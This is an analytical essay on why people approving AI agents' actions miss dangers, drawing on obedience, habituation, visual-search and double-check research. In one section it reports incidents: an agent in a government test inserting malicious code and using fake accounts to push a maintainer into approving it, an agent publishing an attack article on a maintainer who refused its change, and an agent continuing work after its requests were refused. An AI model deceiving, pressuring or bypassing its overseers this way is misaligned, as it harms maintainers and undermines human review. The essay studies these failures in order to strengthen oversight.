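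Varying the wording of the sign-off could also help show whether people approve an action because they believe it is safe or because they feel obliged to. "The security team tested this command and found it safe" gives the approver information about the consequences, while "The team lead wants this done" only implies that somebody is entitled to the approver's cooperation. If only the first statement increases wrongful approvals, approvers are trusting what they take to be expert knowledge. If the second has the same effect on people who can describe the danger, that would be much closer to obedience in Milgram's sense.

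Together, the robot studies and the advice studies suggest that people who defer to a machine more likely do so because they believe it is right than because they see it as an authority. People left dull tasks sooner when a machine was in charge, and in the Toronto experiment they resisted a robot that acted as an authority. But they readily gave up their own judgment when a machine only offered an opinion on something they could not check.

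### An agent that argued with its critics

In July 2026 an AI agent pressured people who were deciding whether to accept its work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The project's maintainer had to approve the code first, so the agent created fake identities and used them to press for approval.

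Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the filters its developer uses to prevent misuse, so the test does not represent how products on the market behave.

Reuters (2026) reported that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malicious code and posted a warning on the project's page. The agent replied from one account that the change was harmless. It used another account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, to agree with that reply and urge the maintainer to accept the change. According to AISI's technical report on the incident, which Willison (2026) highlighted, a fake account presented itself as independent verification.

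Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He checked his suspicion with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and stood by the warning. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons."

AISI says the attempt failed because of human review and good security practice. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage, so they did not have to rely on anyone's description of it. But AISI also warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, because the outcome depended on vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

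This was one case without a control group, and Demir believed he was arguing with a human, so it is weak evidence about whether people defer to AI as such. It does show that an agent can fabricate what makes a request look trustworthy, including a detailed explanation, a professional identity and apparent agreement from a second person. Demir wondered whether he had misread the code, much as Holbrook's participants doubted what they had seen, but he never suggested that the accounts had any right to overrule him.

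The maintainer had an advantage most approvers lack, because a stranger had already objected in public. Milgram's and Burger's results conflict on how much such an objection helps. Nobody knows whether this maintainer would have accepted the code without Demir's warning.

AISI's October 2026 follow-up treats the incident partly as a failure of alignment, meaning the model did not reliably act as people intended or respect its limits. In such a case, the agent's own account of an action is poor evidence for an approver to rely on.

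An agent can also make refusal unpleasant. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The rejection was routine because the project requires a human who can demonstrate an understanding of any new code. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) recounts how the agent then published an angry article about the maintainer, who saw it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change but did not give in.

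Clicking "no" on an ordinary coding agent's prompt still offends nobody, but the matplotlib case shows that this depends on what else the agent can do. If an agent can post in public or message the approver's manager, refusing it could bring back some of the embarrassment that may have kept Milgram's teachers from quitting.

Both of these attempts failed, but the people who resisted them had good reason to be wary. The requests came from strangers, in public, on projects where maintainers expect bad contributions. A developer's own agent usually makes its requests in private and after hours of useful work, which gives it credibility that these agents lacked. Successful deception is also less likely to be discovered, so the known cases probably make people look more resistant than they are.

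## Repeated prompts and time pressure

People can stop judging the requests they approve even when nobody uses authority to push for approval. In a three-week experiment with phone apps, students came to accept almost half of the apps that the researchers, the only authority involved, had told them to refuse.

### Habituation to warnings

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues had 102 students install and rate three apps on their own phones every weekday. Before each installation, the app store listed the permissions the app would get. The students had to reject any app whose list included one of four forbidden permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. They passed a quiz on these permissions before they started. They saw fewer than five lists a day, and more than a third of the lists contained a forbidden permission.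 Among the 55 students whose lists always looked the same, the refusal rate for forbidden apps fell from 87% to 55%. It fell less among students whose lists changed in appearance.

The students passed the quiz and, when the experiment ended, rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, against 2.0 for the harmless ones, so poor comprehension doesn't explain the decline. Inattention might explain it, but students who installed a forbidden app may also have decided that the warnings were exaggerated, because the apps were safe and nothing bad happened. Refusing also meant going back to choose another app, which probably became tiresome.

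In another experiment, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured attention directly by scanning the brains of 15 people and tracking their gaze for about half an hour on each of five days. The participants saw security warnings for three seconds at a time and rated how serious each one was. As the warnings repeated, activity fell in brain areas that process what people see. Their eyes also rested on fewer points per warning, with the average falling from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. To separate habituation from tiredness, the researchers mixed in pictures the participants had not seen before. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

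People look less at a familiar warning without deciding to, and they may not notice. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions. Many of them may believe this and still take in less of each prompt than they did in their first week.

Habituation can even affect a warning someone has never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small box reported their score and they clicked to continue. Once, after either the first or the fifteenth picture, a security warning appeared instead. One of these warnings, a request for the user's location, looked much like the score box. The published odds imply that about 25% of people allowed it after the first picture and about 46% after the fifteenth. People who saw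 it after the fifteenth also answered faster and moved the mouse more quickly.

Two warnings that looked different from the score box showed no such rise. However, they also concerned different risks, and few people accepted them at any point, so appearance may not fully explain the difference. As a check for tiredness, some people saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning, and they dismissed it no faster after fifteen pictures than after one. A later article with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports that habituation carried over to new warnings in two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment.

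A coding agent usually asks about harmless and dangerous commands in the same box, with the same question, so a developer who has clicked through hundreds of requests to run tests may already be habituated to the prompt for `rm -rf` when it first appears. Habituation from other software could also have contributed to the early approvals in Anthropic's trial.

### Missing what is rare

Dangerous requests are also easy to miss because they are rare. In visual search experiments, people look through a series of displays and say whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing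 the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it even in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no decisions, offers two possible reasons for the extra misses. Suppose that every prompt gives the approver an impression of danger, and that the approver refuses when the impression is strong enough. Misses will rise if dangerous and harmless prompts become harder to tell apart, which is a loss of sensitivity. They will also rise if the approver starts to demand a stronger impression before refusing, which is a higher threshold. If *H* is the catch rate, *F* is the rate of false refusals, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then:

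sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

An approver with a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 0 catches 84% of dangerous requests and refuses 16% of harmless ones. If the threshold rises to 1 and sensitivity stays the same, the approver catches 50% of dangerous requests and refuses about 2% of harmless ones.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. Their threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (their sensitivity) did not reliably change. The true shift in threshold is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which often means that weaker results went unpublished. Few of the studies made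 targets rarer than 1%, so they are weak evidence about approvers if dangerous requests are rarer than that.

The shift was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. People who approve agents' actions get this feedback more reliably when they were right to approve. A harmless command runs without trouble, which confirms that the approval was correct, but approvers may discover the damage from a wrongful approval days later or not at all.

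Raising the threshold is partly sensible, because when one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a faint suspicion is nearly always a false alarm. But the best threshold also depends on how much harm each type of error does, and deleting a home directory is far worse for a developer than spending half a minute checking a harmless command.

Boredom may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed the T more often when it appeared in 10% of displays than in 50%, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of that gap.

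This result is hard to reconcile with the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined. People whose minds wandered also reported more targets that weren't there, so their sensitivity fell, whereas rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity across the 29 publications. The difference may be because Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback. Without feedback, thresholds should have moved less than usual, so mind wandering would account for more of the misses. Approvers seldom hear about their mistakes either, so boredom may matter more for them than it does in a typical laboratory study.

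People seem to miss rare targets more often even when they don't rush. In *No stone unturned*, people had to rotate virtual cubes to find a T on one of the sides. They missed more Ts when Ts were rare, even though they did not give up sooner on displays without one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments by Wolfe's group in which forcing people to answer more slowly did not improve their detection of rare targets.

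Rarity and habituation usually occur together at approval prompts, but either can cause errors without the other. Students in the app-store experiment stopped refusing forbidden permissions even though they saw them constantly. In visual search, people miss rare targets even though each display is arranged differently.

### Wrong advice and missing alarms

Automation bias can lead people to make commission errors, where they follow a machine's wrong advice, or omission errors, where they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. An agent that asks for approval is in effect recommending its own action, so every request to approve a bad action risks a commission error.

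Omission errors can happen without a prompt. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Someone who relies on prompts to know when to pay attention would probably have noticed nothing wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar shortcut among experienced developers, who assume that an agent's code is correct because it passed its automated tests, even though those tests can't be relied on to find faults that nobody thought to test for.

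Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured commission errors among 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts looked at 20 tissue images and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, they estimated again with an AI system that was highly accurate on only about half of the images. In both rounds, they worked against a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

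The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of genetic test requires. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI ended up wrong, as the AI was. In another 29, the AI led an expert to correct a mistake. By this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, but it reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to about 12.

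The 7% is a share of all AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. Experts must have abandoned more than 7% of their correct judgments when the AI's advice was wrong. But the AI may not have caused all 38 errors. Pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and the same expert might well give a different answer two weeks later. No group made both estimates without the AI, so the study can't show how many experts would have changed their minds anyway.

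Time pressure did not raise the number of overturned judgments, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. However, the error rate could have been about four percentage points higher under pressure without the study detecting it. Wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under pressure and 19.4 without it. This hints that pressure made the errors larger, but with so few cases the gap could easily be chance.

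The countdown had a clearer effect on how far the experts moved towards the AI's figure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. At these averages, an expert who first estimates 20% and then sees the AI suggest 40% would give a final answer of 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it. If the first estimate was correct, these answers would both count as errors, which may be why the number of errors did not change.

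Moving about halfway is also what a sensible person might do with an independent second opinion as good as their own. The experts were not simply accepting whatever appeared on the screen. An approver can't compromise this way, because they must either allow the command or refuse it. A little more trust in the agent changes the outcome only if the approver was already nearly undecided.

Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and another in which they depended less.

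### Deadlines at work

Approval prompts usually stay open until the developer answers, so the time pressure comes from the developer's other work. A ten-second countdown imitates that pressure poorly. Burger thought that a lack of time to reflect contributed to obedience in Milgram's laboratory, and some of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2026 described leaving themselves no time to reflect. One, who had three hours to deliver some work, said "I'm not going to read anything" and planned to test the result and ship it. Another often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something".

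In the survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information. The question combined all three causes, so the survey doesn't measure how much of this was due to deadlines.

Practitioners also adjust their attention to the task and the agent. About 70% watched more closely when the work was important or risky, and 31.8% supervised the agent less once it had proved reliable. Importance and urgency often coincide, for instance when a major release is late, and the survey did not cover which affects attention more when they do. People may check least carefully on some of the occasions when a mistake would do the most harm.

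One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones and said, "So after that, I stopped caring". This could be habituation or growing trust, and the interviewee may not know which. Salerno and colleagues warn companies not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, because the approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Interviews probably make deadlines look more important than habituation, since people know when they are in a hurry but don't notice when their eyes skip part of a familiar dialog box.

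### Fatigue now and lost skill later

Mitchell and colleagues connect approval fatigue with a more gradual loss of ability. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. They argue that routine approvals encourage quick, automatic thinking, and that people do not easily switch to slow, deliberate thinking in the middle of a task. People need to make that switch when a prompt is dangerous, but they get little warning.

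The argument about skill goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. A developer who lets an agent write all the shell commands may gradually lose the ability to understand them, and paying closer attention would then help little.

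There is little direct evidence that approvers lose skill over time. Salerno and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Balepur and others in which students using coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. In the pathology experiment, people with more years of experience relied less on the AI. Both findings suggest that skill matters, but neither study followed approvers over months to see whether they got worse. Loss of skill also can't explain a decline within a single session.

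### Why the catch rate falls during a session

Most of the evidence on repetition is consistent with inattention. People looked less and answered faster as similar messages accumulated, even though no one was pressing them to comply. The pathologists, by contrast, examined the image and then yielded to the AI. This is closer to deference, though to the AI's apparent knowledge rather than to any right to give orders.

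In Anthropic's trial, the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition alone can produce a drop of this size. In the app-store experiment, each additional warning cut the odds that a student would refuse a forbidden app by about 2.7%, so 50 warnings cut the odds to roughly a quarter of their starting value. The odds of a catch in Anthropic's trial fell by about the same proportion. The close match is partly luck, because the students saw 50 warnings over about two weeks and could recover each night.

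Haste explains the decline less well. A tester who hurried throughout would have been as likely to miss the command early in the session as late, so haste could explain the decline only if testers hurried more as the session went on. They might have done so if they were trying to finish. But players of scalex.dev's game caught about two-thirds of the threats with only 60 seconds for the whole series, which suggests that people can work fast and still notice danger when they are looking for it.

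Growing trust explains the evidence about as well as habituation does, because a tester who learned that danger was rare would also have needed more reason to refuse. But this trust counts as deference only if the tester suspected the problem.

Counting false refusals would be a weak way to tell whether testers had raised their threshold for refusing or stopped reading some prompts. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless prompts early in the session. If their threshold rose while their sensitivity stayed the same, false refusals would fall to about 0.5% by the time the catch rate fell to 5%. If they instead approved seven in ten prompts without reading them, false refusals would fall to about 0.9%. Telling these apart would take thousands of prompts, and the result would depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

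Researchers could learn more by changing one thing after 50 harmless prompts and then showing the dangerous command. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of recovery in the catch rate:

| Change after 50 prompts | If habituation is the cause | If haste is the cause | If trust in the agent is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short break, with the same deadline | Partial recovery | No recovery | Little recovery |
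| A prompt that looks unfamiliar | Recovery | No recovery | Little recovery |
| More time to finish the task | No recovery | Recovery | No recovery |
| A new agent, with the same style of prompt | No recovery | No recovery | Recovery |

If the trial included a fifth group that experienced no change, it would need about 100 testers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a full recovery from 5% to 17%. Detecting a recovery to only 11% would take about 320 per group, or 1,600 in all, roughly 50% more than Anthropic's vendor recruited.

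An eye tracker could also show whether testers looked at the dangerous part of the command. Someone who is habituated, hurried or trusting may never look at the `~/`, while someone who defers despite a doubt should look at it, probably for longer than usual. People in visual search experiments sometimes look straight at a rare target and still fail to recognise it, so researchers would still need to ask testers what the command would have done.

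## Second reviewers, call-backs and rules for challenging a request

Obedience in Milgram's laboratory depended heavily on who else was present and what they said. A company can also change the social situation around an approval prompt by adding a second reviewer, agreeing in advance on how staff should challenge a request, or having the approver contact the person who supposedly made it.

Suppose an agent that processes invoices asks an approver to pay €18,000 to a supplier the company has never used, and says that the head of purchasing has agreed. The supplier may be genuine, or a fraudster may have sent the agent a forged invoice.

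### How two reviewers miss the same request

The case for a second reviewer draws on Milgram's finding that obedience fell to 10% when two peers refused, although Burger found no effect when a single person refused. A company doesn't have to rely on either result if it lets each reviewer stop a payment alone. Neither reviewer then needs to see the other refuse first, and the second reviewer mainly adds another chance to notice a problem.

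An independent check is a second check made without knowing the first checker's answer. Let *m*₁ be the chance that the first reviewer misses a bad request, and *m*₂ the chance that the second reviewer misses one that the first has already missed. The chance that both miss it is:

joint miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂

If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, *m*₂ is the second reviewer's usual miss rate. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of fraudulent payments would then both miss only 9% of them.

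Shared information raises *m*₂. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved the payment may accept that answer without looking. If this happens in a share *c* of cases, and both reviewers otherwise miss a share *m* of bad requests, then:

joint miss rate = *m* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*]

When *m* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.5, the result is 19.5%. With the same *m* and a *c* of 1, the result is 30%, and the second reviewer adds no protection.

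Shared blame can do as much damage without any copying, because people may try less hard when somebody else is also responsible. These invented figures show both effects:

| Who reviews the payment | Bad requests missed |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% |
| Two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated | 9% |
| Two reviewers, the second copying the first half the time | 19.5% |
| Two reviewers who relax and each miss 45% | 20% |
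| Two reviewers who relax, the second also copying half the time | 33% |

In the last row, the two reviewers do worse than one person working alone.

Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands, so two testers chosen at random would catch about 25% if their mistakes were unrelated. On the same assumption, it would take about 15 testers to match the automated reviewer's 89%. These estimates are optimistic because some commands may be hard for everybody to recognise. If all the testers recognised the same 13.6% of commands and no others, a hundred testers would catch no more than one tester would.

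A second reviewer also refuses some genuine requests. Suppose the company receives 1,000 requests to pay new suppliers, 10 of them fraudulent, and each reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of the genuine ones. One reviewer would let three frauds through and refuse about 30 genuine payments. Two would let about one fraud through, at best, and refuse about 59 genuine payments if either can reject a request. At five minutes per review, the second check would take 83 hours, or roughly 40 hours for each extra fraud stopped. That is worthwhile when a fraud costs €18,000, but not for commands that do little harm.

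### What happens when nurses check twice

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, compared single and double checks by emergency and critical care nurses in a simulated case of sepsis. According to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Independent Double Checks*, double-checking raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, and of a wrong weight-based dose from 9% to 33%.

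The dose result could be partly chance, because each group had only about 20 pairs of nurses. But a second person would plausibly help more with a wrong label, which anyone can see, than with a wrong dose, which somebody has to calculate. Similarly, a second reviewer might spot an unfamiliar supplier's name but not know whether the company ordered the goods.

A larger trial from Johanna Westbrook's team at Macquarie University, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), tested checks that were properly independent. In 41 simulated sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines with errors planted among them. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors. Pairs caught 77.7% but took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

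The second nurse helped, but much less than the formula predicts. Nurses working alone missed 33.7% of errors, so pairs should have missed about 11% if the two nurses' mistakes were unrelated. They missed 22%. Some of the gap was due to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect an error in a pair than alone. If that applied to both members of a pair, the predicted joint miss rate would rise to about 16%. The rest of the gap may be due to errors that were hard for both nurses to see.

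The effect of double-checking depended heavily on experience. Nurses with at least five years' experience caught 63.2% alone and 82.5% with independent double-checking. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% with double-checking, a drop that could be due to chance. They also did clearly worse as the first checker in a pair than they did alone. Nobody had checked before them, so they couldn't have been copying, and more likely relied on the colleague who would check next. A company that pairs a junior approver with a senior one should expect some of the same reliance, and the junior approver may be the more careful of the two when working alone.

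Double checks on real wards are rarely independent. Westbrook describes an observational study of more than 5,100 doses given by 298 nurses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required independent double checks for nearly 70% of the doses, but only 1% of the checks were independent. Nurses shared information during 93% of the checks, and double-checking was not associated with fewer or less severe errors.

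ISMP gives an example of how sharing the first person's answer undermines a second check. A nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague will then tend to see what the nurse has told them to expect. A software team creates the same problem when it shows the second approver a prompt marked "Approved by Anna". Even without that label, the second approver can infer Anna's answer if they receive only requests she has approved. To prevent this, they would have to see every request, or at least some that Anna refused.

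People seem to prefer the weaker kind of check. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, three-quarters of practitioners preferred to check together, and only a quarter regarded independence as essential. Some checks are also very incomplete. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double check. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable at the time of the double check, and all of them reached the patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without recognising the error.

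A second reviewer can look thorough and still miss more than someone working alone. For *Lean back or lean in* (2023), researchers in Berlin had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot made no mistakes for three rounds, then missed five defects in the last round. Students working alone found 4.2 of the five on average, while those following the robot found 3.3, even though they inspected almost all of each board and did not rush. A manager who checked only their review times might not have noticed a problem. The same would apply to an approver who reads prompts after an automated reviewer has passed them.

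Making each person answerable for their own decisions seems to help. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring of an automated system, and expected only the team's result to count, found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even their combined results were no better than one person's. When they expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and pairs together did better than one person. This also fits Milgram's idea that people enter an "agentic state" when they don't feel responsible, but the experiment involved no authority, so it is better evidence about effort than about obedience. For payments, the company could record each reviewer's decision separately and tell both reviewers that it will compare their decisions with the payments later found to be fraudulent.

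### When a second check is worth having

Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring routine double checks. Each check takes six to nine minutes, and in one children's hospital they took about 300 nursing hours a day. When an American children's intensive care unit dropped mandatory checks for high-risk medicines, monitoring of 4,417 children over 40 months found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths in hospital. ISMP defends double checks but wants fewer of them, used where an error would do the most harm.

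Both positions accept that a routine second signature achieves little, and the reviews support them on that point. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) found nine studies outside healthcare, on aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. None of the nine showed that two people detected errors better than one.

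When a company does use two people, it still helps to have them check independently. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains, and those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together.

AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments* describes a randomised trial with 1,680 patients in six emergency departments, where systematic cross-checks between doctors cut adverse events by 40%. The researchers point out that a single physician often manages an emergency patient's care, without the ward rounds and staff meetings that other patients benefit from. A second opinion may therefore help more when nobody else would have looked at the case. This applies to many approval prompts, because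 a developer working with a coding agent is usually alone.

ISMP's account of why double checks fail suggests that a second reviewer also needs a separate source of information. It distinguishes one person's slips, such as a miscalculation, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A colleague is unlikely to repeat the miscalculation but may well misread the same label. An agent's description of its own action can mislead two approvers in the same way. Even if they never speak to each other, both can believe "Payment for packaging, agreed with purchasing" because both read it. For a payment to a new supplier, the second reviewer should start from the company's own purchase order and see the agent's summary only afterwards, if at all.

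### Two people for a face match

The EU AI Act already includes a two-person rule, though it covers very few agents. Article 14(5), part of the article on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as face unlock on a phone. EU or national law can also lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, which could exclude many of the most important uses.

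The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation postponed the obligations for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

There seems to be no trial of this rule, and the hospital evidence on whether it would work is mixed. The word "separately" rules out one person signing for two, but it doesn't clearly rule out the second person knowing the first person's answer. Both people also start from a match the machine has proposed, so a stranger who looks very like the person on the list can mislead two careful people in the same way. Article 14 also expects overseers to be able to stay aware of automation bias, but people who are aware of the bias can still be affected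 by it.

This rule does not cover payment agents. A company that adopted it voluntarily would bear roughly the cost of the second reviewer worked out above, and would also have to find two people competent to judge each payment.

### Learning to challenge a senior

A second reviewer helps little if they notice a problem but keep quiet. The obedience experiments suggest that refusing can feel rude and that being told refusal is allowed is often not enough, so people may also need to practice objecting.

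In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear fault. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make the captain land. In the years after this and other crashes, airlines introduced crew resource management, which trains captains to ask the crew for information and junior crew members to press a concern until somebody deals with it.

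One of its tools is the two-challenge rule. A junior who sees a danger says so, and says it again if the first attempt gets no adequate answer. If the second also fails, the junior takes stronger action, such as stopping the procedure or calling someone more senior. In the medical version, each challenge pairs an observation with a question about the other person's reasoning. An approver questioning the payment might tell the head of purchasing, "This supplier isn't on our list and wants the money today. Why are we paying before the goods arrive?" Other scripts escalate in steps. *Twelve Tips for running in-situ simulation during a Coronavirus pandemic* mentions one that goes from "concern" through "uncomfortable" and "unsafe" to "stop".

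Simulations make it fairly clear why juniors need such scripts. In *Facing hierarchy*, a supervising physician endorsed a wrong decision in front of trainee doctors. One trainee said afterwards, "At the end, I did not challenge", explaining that the supervisor was on the staff while the speaker was only in training. Another reasoned that supervisors "have the clinical experience behind them". The first trainee deferred to rank and the second to presumed knowledge, two kinds of deference seen throughout the obedience research.

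Embarrassment depends on who else is present, as well as on the superior. In another simulation study, *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, low-ranking team members mostly attributed their weak challenges, or their silence, to the patient being awake. An approver who has to question a payment in a group chat with the supplier's representative might hesitate for the same reason, so a private way to object could help.

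In *Speaking Up Against Hierarchy*, Da Silva, Peisachovich and colleagues (2020) tested two ways of teaching the two-challenge rule to 83 nursing students. One group studied a written case and slides about the rule. The other used an interactive video in which they chose what to say and could practise repeatedly. Each student then took part in a simulation where an actor playing a senior nurse pointed to the wrong place for an injection. In the video group, 82% used the rule correctly, compared with 39% in the other group.

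The gap is too large to be chance. But there was no untrained group, so the study can't show how many students would have objected anyway. The observers counted only correct use of the rule, which required both an observation and a question. A student who just said "That's the wrong place" might have protected a real patient and still counted as a failure. The senior nurse also gave way every time after two challenges, which real seniors don't always do.

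Other evidence on training is mixed. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* cites an experiment in which anaesthesia trainees who were taught the rule challenged other doctors more often and more effectively. Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, describe the results of training people to speak up as inconsistent overall. They also note that questions and suggestions are easier to dismiss than a direct challenge, which is a reason not to stop at the first polite query.

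Training of this kind can only help people who have noticed a problem. If approvers notice half of the fraudulent payments, and training raises the share who object from 39% to 82%, the catch rate rises from about 20% to 41%. If they notice one in ten, the catch rate rises from about 4% to 8%. Practice in objecting could have helped only about half of Hofling's compliant nurses, because the rest said they had not noticed the overdose.

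The rule takes little time, because approvers use it only when they are worried. Asking the head of purchasing two questions might take five minutes, and there should be few false refusals because a genuine payment would go ahead after a good answer. The social discomfort of asking is less predictable. In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, a study of written scenarios in cancer care, between 45% and 96% of doctors and nurses said they would speak up, depending on the case. The discomfort they expected to feel predicted their answers almost as well as the harm they expected to the patient. These answers are predictions of their own behaviour, and people tend to make such predictions too favourably.

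The two challenges would probably work less well if the approver directed them at the agent. A senior nurse who hears an objection may realise the mistake, but an agent can answer every question fluently whether or not the payment is sound. Demir began to doubt a correct suspicion when an agent argued back. Nobody appears to have tested the two-challenge rule on people who approve agents' actions. If a company adopts it, the payment should stay on hold after the second challenge until the approver has seen evidence from a source other than the agent.

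### Calling back on a known number

In a call-back, the approver obtains that evidence by contacting the person who supposedly made or approved the request, through a channel that the request did not supply. Banks recommend call-backs to guard against business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a supplier or colleague and ask for money or a change of account details. J.P. Morgan cites an FBI figure of more than $2.77 billion in losses from this fraud in 2024.

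Under J.P. Morgan's *JPM Call Back Guidelines*, staff make an outgoing call rather than rely on an incoming one. They take the number from the company's own records, never from the email, invoice or attachment. They speak to the person accountable for the new instructions, not just any employee of the supplier.

A call-back can fail if the phone number comes from the request being checked. Wells Fargo's *Understand business email compromise fraud* describes an accounts clerk who received an email, apparently from a known supplier, asking for a change of bank account. It was a busy day, so the clerk rang the number given in the email. The fraudster answered and confirmed the request, and the clerk changed the account. The next day the clerk's team sent $620,000.

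Of the obedience findings, Hofling's study supports call-backs most directly, because ringing the psychiatry department through the hospital's switchboard would probably have exposed "Dr Smith" as an impostor. A call-back can also create the kind of disagreement between authorities that made most of Milgram's participants stop, since the real head of purchasing can contradict the person or agent using that name.

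If the company requires a call for every new supplier, the call no longer shows distrust, because the employee is only following the procedure. The employee also has to call when nothing looks wrong, so call-backs can prevent failures caused by inattention, which training people to object cannot.

No published trial seems to measure how much fraud call-backs prevent. Banks publish losses and individual cases, which show that fraud is common and that a careless call-back can fail. RBS's *Why are call-backs so important in fighting fraud*, for example, says a good process could save a business thousands, but supports this with the £83.3 million that UK businesses lost in 2023 to scams including invoice redirection. That figure is not broken down by whether the victims had called back. The case for call-backs rests mainly on reasoning, which is strong when the fraudster controls the email account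 but not the telephone.

Call-backs work less well for a new supplier, because the company has no trusted number on file. J.P. Morgan warns that searching for one online is risky, since criminals create fake websites and search results. It is better to call the head of purchasing first, whose number is in the staff directory. The approver should also ask an open question, such as "Which supplier did you approve, and for how much?", so that the head of purchasing has to recall the order. "You approved the €18,000, didn't you?" invites a yes from a busy person, much as the nurse with the syringe does.

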